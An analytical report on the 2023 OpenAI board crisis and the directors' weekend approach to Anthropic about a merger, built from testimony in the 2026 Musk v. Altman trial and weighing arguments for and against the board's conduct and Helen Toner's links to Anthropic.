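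McCauley's explanation, according to Vocolife, was that Murati got cold feet after employees revolted. In her deposition, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported, McCauley said the directors had heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them "There's been an evil coup". She defended the firing at length, citing Altman's resistance to oversight and "repeated crisis events". Neither The Mendocino Voice nor The Verge quoted her on the merger, so her view of it is not known from the press coverage.

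Murati's recorded testimony supports part of the directors' case. *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports her saying that Altman would tell one person one thing and the next person the opposite. But she wanted him back. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) quote her as saying that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted". She had agreed with the directors about Altman's faults but had not agreed to help remove him, and they seem to have realized this only after they fired him.

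Vocolife says that her refusal pushed the board towards more extreme options, and that the entire executive team was threatening to resign when Toner considered the merger. The dates are consistent with a threat from the executives. The employees' letter came out on Monday, and by Sutskever's account the talks with Anthropic were already over by then, so the directors cannot have approached Anthropic in response to it.

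### Sutskever in court

Sutskever gave the jury a shorter version of his deposition testimony. He confirmed that the remaining directors had met Anthropic about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He said he was "not excited" about merging OpenAI with another company. In the deposition, he had said he was "very unhappy" about the proposal and had objected to Anthropic in particular. The milder wording may reflect the question he was asked, and Reuters did not report the full exchange.

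He also testified that he had avoided the internet for most of the weekend and did not know at first about Microsoft's plan to hire Altman and the staff. One of the four people deciding OpenAI's future therefore knew little about what Altman's supporters were preparing. This does not weaken his account of the call with Anthropic, since he was on it.

### The lawsuit and the verdict

Musk accused Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of betraying a charity's mission in order to enrich insiders. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) reported that he wanted the court to return OpenAI to a non-profit structure, remove Altman and Brockman, and award the non-profit about $130 billion. Reuters put the sum at $150 billion. On 18 May, an advisory jury took less than two hours to side with OpenAI, finding that Musk had sued too late. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that he planned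 to appeal.

The merger talks had almost no bearing on that result, which depended on when Musk knew about the plans for a for-profit company. His lawyers did rely heavily on the events of the weekend of the talks. According to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*, they cited the firing to argue that even OpenAI's board had not trusted Altman. The verdict did not settle whether the directors were right to fire him or to speak to Anthropic.

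### Reasons to consider a merger

The directors' best defence is that they owed their duty to OpenAI's mission and not to its investors. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury that this is true of non-profit boards generally. He said that choosing the chief executive is one of such a board's most important tasks, and that it may dismiss one who is not advancing the mission. Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, and OpenAI's lawyer attacked his ignorance of AI, but his description of a non-profit board's role is conventional. On this view, the directors could not rule out a merger merely because it would reduce the value of OpenAI's shares.

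The directors also had few alternatives. Murati did not want to continue, the executives were threatening to leave, and Altman was asking for a new board as a condition of his return. Amodei had run much of OpenAI's research and was already running a company that trained the same kind of model. A merger would have supplied managers and researchers to replace at least some of those who left. Friedman, Wang and Shear could offer nothing comparable. The directors could also telephone Anthropic to learn whether it was interested and still refuse a deal.

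OpenAI's Charter gives this defence limited support. It commits OpenAI to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that "comes close to building AGI before we do". It gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. Anthropic could reasonably claim to be value-aligned and safety-conscious, because its founders had left OpenAI to work on safety and had held back their first chatbot. But it did not meet the second condition. In November 2023 it was behind OpenAI, which was larger and had the leading model, GPT-4, and there is no sign that the directors thought Anthropic would reach AGI first.

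The version OpenAI gave its investors in 2019 described merging with a like-minded organisation to avoid a race, which better matches the board's approach to Anthropic that weekend. A merger would have ended the race between OpenAI and Anthropic, although Google and others would have gone on competing. The directors could therefore fairly say that OpenAI had always contemplated such a merger, but not that the Charter obliged them to seek one. None of them cited the Charter in the reported testimony.

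### Reasons against

Critics of the board objected first to how it made decisions. Field and Lopatto summarised the omissions Toner was questioned about. The directors had not let Altman or Brockman give their side of the story, pulled their personnel files, or consulted Microsoft, other investors or customers. Sutskever said in his deposition that the process was rushed because the board was "inexperienced" in board matters. His memo had named people the directors might want to interview, but as far as he knew they interviewed none of them.

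These complaints about the firing apply more strongly to a merger. The directors had discussed Altman's conduct for weeks, but they spent only a day or so considering whether to give Anthropic control of OpenAI, and there is no sign that they valued either company or read the contracts a merger would affect. In his testimony, Schizer criticised OpenAI for giving up value to Microsoft and other investors, in 2023 and again in 2025, without properly assessing what the non-profit received in return. Had the board agreed to a merger over that weekend, it would have done the same on a larger scale.

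The directors told almost nobody before they acted. This secrecy was partly defensible, because wide consultation might have ended the discussions if Sutskever's fears about Altman were right. But the need for secrecy does not explain why they had no successor ready to defend the decision. If they had secured Murati's public support first, or chosen somebody else, they might never have needed to consider Anthropic.

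The staff were a more immediate problem. OpenAI's value lay largely in its researchers, and most of them wanted Altman and Brockman back. Amodei had left after a long quarrel with both men. According to gentic.news's summary of an investigation by The New Yorker, he had kept more than 200 pages of private notes about his concerns. Employees would have seen his appointment as a victory for the side that had lost the old dispute. Altman could also offer them somewhere else to work. Nadella testified that what began as people leaving became talk of "creating a new company", and that he wanted to be sure Altman and Brockman joined Microsoft rather than starting a competitor.

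The threat of resignations can therefore support either side of the argument. It gave the directors a reason to look for outside help, but a merger would probably have made more people resign. The directors could have justified a merger only if they expected to lose most of the staff anyway, or if they thought a much smaller OpenAI under Amodei would serve the mission better than a large one under Altman.

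Microsoft had at least as much power to obstruct a merger as the staff did. Asked at the trial about his remark that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them", Nadella explained that it supplied OpenAI's computing and built products on its models, and said he had meant to reassure customers. Zilis, the former OpenAI director, told the jury that the remark had terrified her because it implied complete control. On either account, Anthropic, whose backers included Microsoft's rivals, would have needed Microsoft's cooperation to run the merged company. The directors may have known this and wanted to hear whether Anthropic saw a way to deal with that dependence.

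Some investors thought the directors were the wrong people for the board. After the firing, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla wrote in The Information mocking Toner's academic title and blaming the directors' "religion" of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by evidence and calculation and has funded much work on AI risk. Khosla's firm had invested in OpenAI and stood to lose from its collapse. His excerpted argument is mostly about entrepreneurial experience, which would have helped the directors foresee the revolt. It is weaker as an argument about their loyalty, because worrying about the dangers of AI does not make a director disloyal to a non-profit whose mission is to make AI safe and beneficial.

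### Toner's links to Anthropic

OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, raised a more personal suspicion when she questioned Sutskever in October 2025. Before asking about the merger, she asked him to confirm that Toner and Karnofsky had both been associated with Open Philanthropy, and that Karnofsky was married to Daniela Amodei. Sutskever had only "vague knowledge" of Toner's link to the foundation. He confirmed the marriage and believed that Karnofsky had himself been associated with Anthropic at some point.

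Eddy then turned to the paper that Toner had published with two co-authors in October 2023, on how governments and companies can make their promises about AI believable by making sacrifices. The paper compared OpenAI's release of ChatGPT unfavourably with Anthropic's decision to delay its own chatbot, which it treated as a sacrifice that showed restraint. Sutskever remembered little of the criticism but remembered the praise for Anthropic. He thought publishing the paper was "a strange thing" for a director of OpenAI to do, and "not far from obviously inappropriate".

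The paper also damaged relations within the board. According to Field and Lopatto, Altman told Sutskever that another director had suggested Toner should resign over it, but that director denied saying so. The director was McCauley, who confirmed in her deposition that this was one of the incidents behind the firing. Toner therefore had a recent reason to distrust Altman, unrelated to any liking for Anthropic, and that distrust is another possible source of bias in her judgment that weekend.

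Toner's answers address some of the suspicion. She denied on X that she had set up the call, and she testified that the merger was one of several difficult options, which is not how someone would describe a long-held plan. In a passage of her deposition that Heath quotes, she also said the directors had agreed that a conflict of interest required close involvement with a company training advanced language models to compete with OpenAI's. She was explaining why she had been surprised when Altman proposed in April 2023 that D'Angelo leave the board over Quora's service Poe.

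By that test Toner had no conflict. Eddy identified no job, shareholding or advisory role that she held at Anthropic. Her connection to the company ran through a foundation to Karnofsky, and then to his wife. Karnofsky had a family interest in Anthropic's success, but he had left OpenAI's board and had no vote. D'Angelo had a more direct business relationship with Anthropic, through Poe, but Eddy's questions to Sutskever about ties to Anthropic focused on Toner.

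However, the test was designed to decide who could sit on the board, and a merger calls for a stricter one. A director with friends or former colleagues at the other company would normally tell the rest of the board and might leave the negotiations to someone else. It is not publicly known whether Toner did either. The other directors probably knew most of the facts already, because Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley had served on the board with Karnofsky, and Toner's paper was public. Her connections might explain why she took the idea seriously, and perhaps why the others heard about it from her, but they do not show that she arranged the call or wanted Anthropic to win. The directors also approached Friedman, Wang and Shear, which they had no reason to do if they wanted to hand OpenAI to Anthropic.

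### The remark about destroying the company

Eddy also asked Sutskever whether Toner had told employees that allowing the company to be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. He remembered her saying so at a meeting where the executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied, in Sutskever's words, "something to the effect of that it is consistent", and he thought she had put it even more directly.

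Toner's position is defensible as a statement about a non-profit's duties. A charity can close a subsidiary that no longer serves its purpose, and a board that could never accept the company's failure would have to give in whenever the staff threatened to leave. Sutskever himself said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which the answer would be yes, but that at that point it was "definitely 'No'" for him. He and Toner may have disagreed less about the principle than about whether OpenAI's circumstances were that extreme.

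Toner made a similar point in December 2023, when she told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI was a "very unusual organization" whose non-profit mission "comes first". According to Fortune (2023), she also accused the company of using an "intimidation tactic" to get her to reinstate Altman. If she understood the executives' warning as part of that pressure, she was refusing to be threatened, not proposing to close OpenAI. Her reply was still a poor way to address managers whose cooperation she needed, most of whom had no part in the dispute with Altman.

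The remark has little to do with the merger. Sutskever did not connect the two, and a merger was a way to continue OpenAI's research under different leadership. If Toner had been content to see the company destroyed, she would not have needed to consider Anthropic's help.
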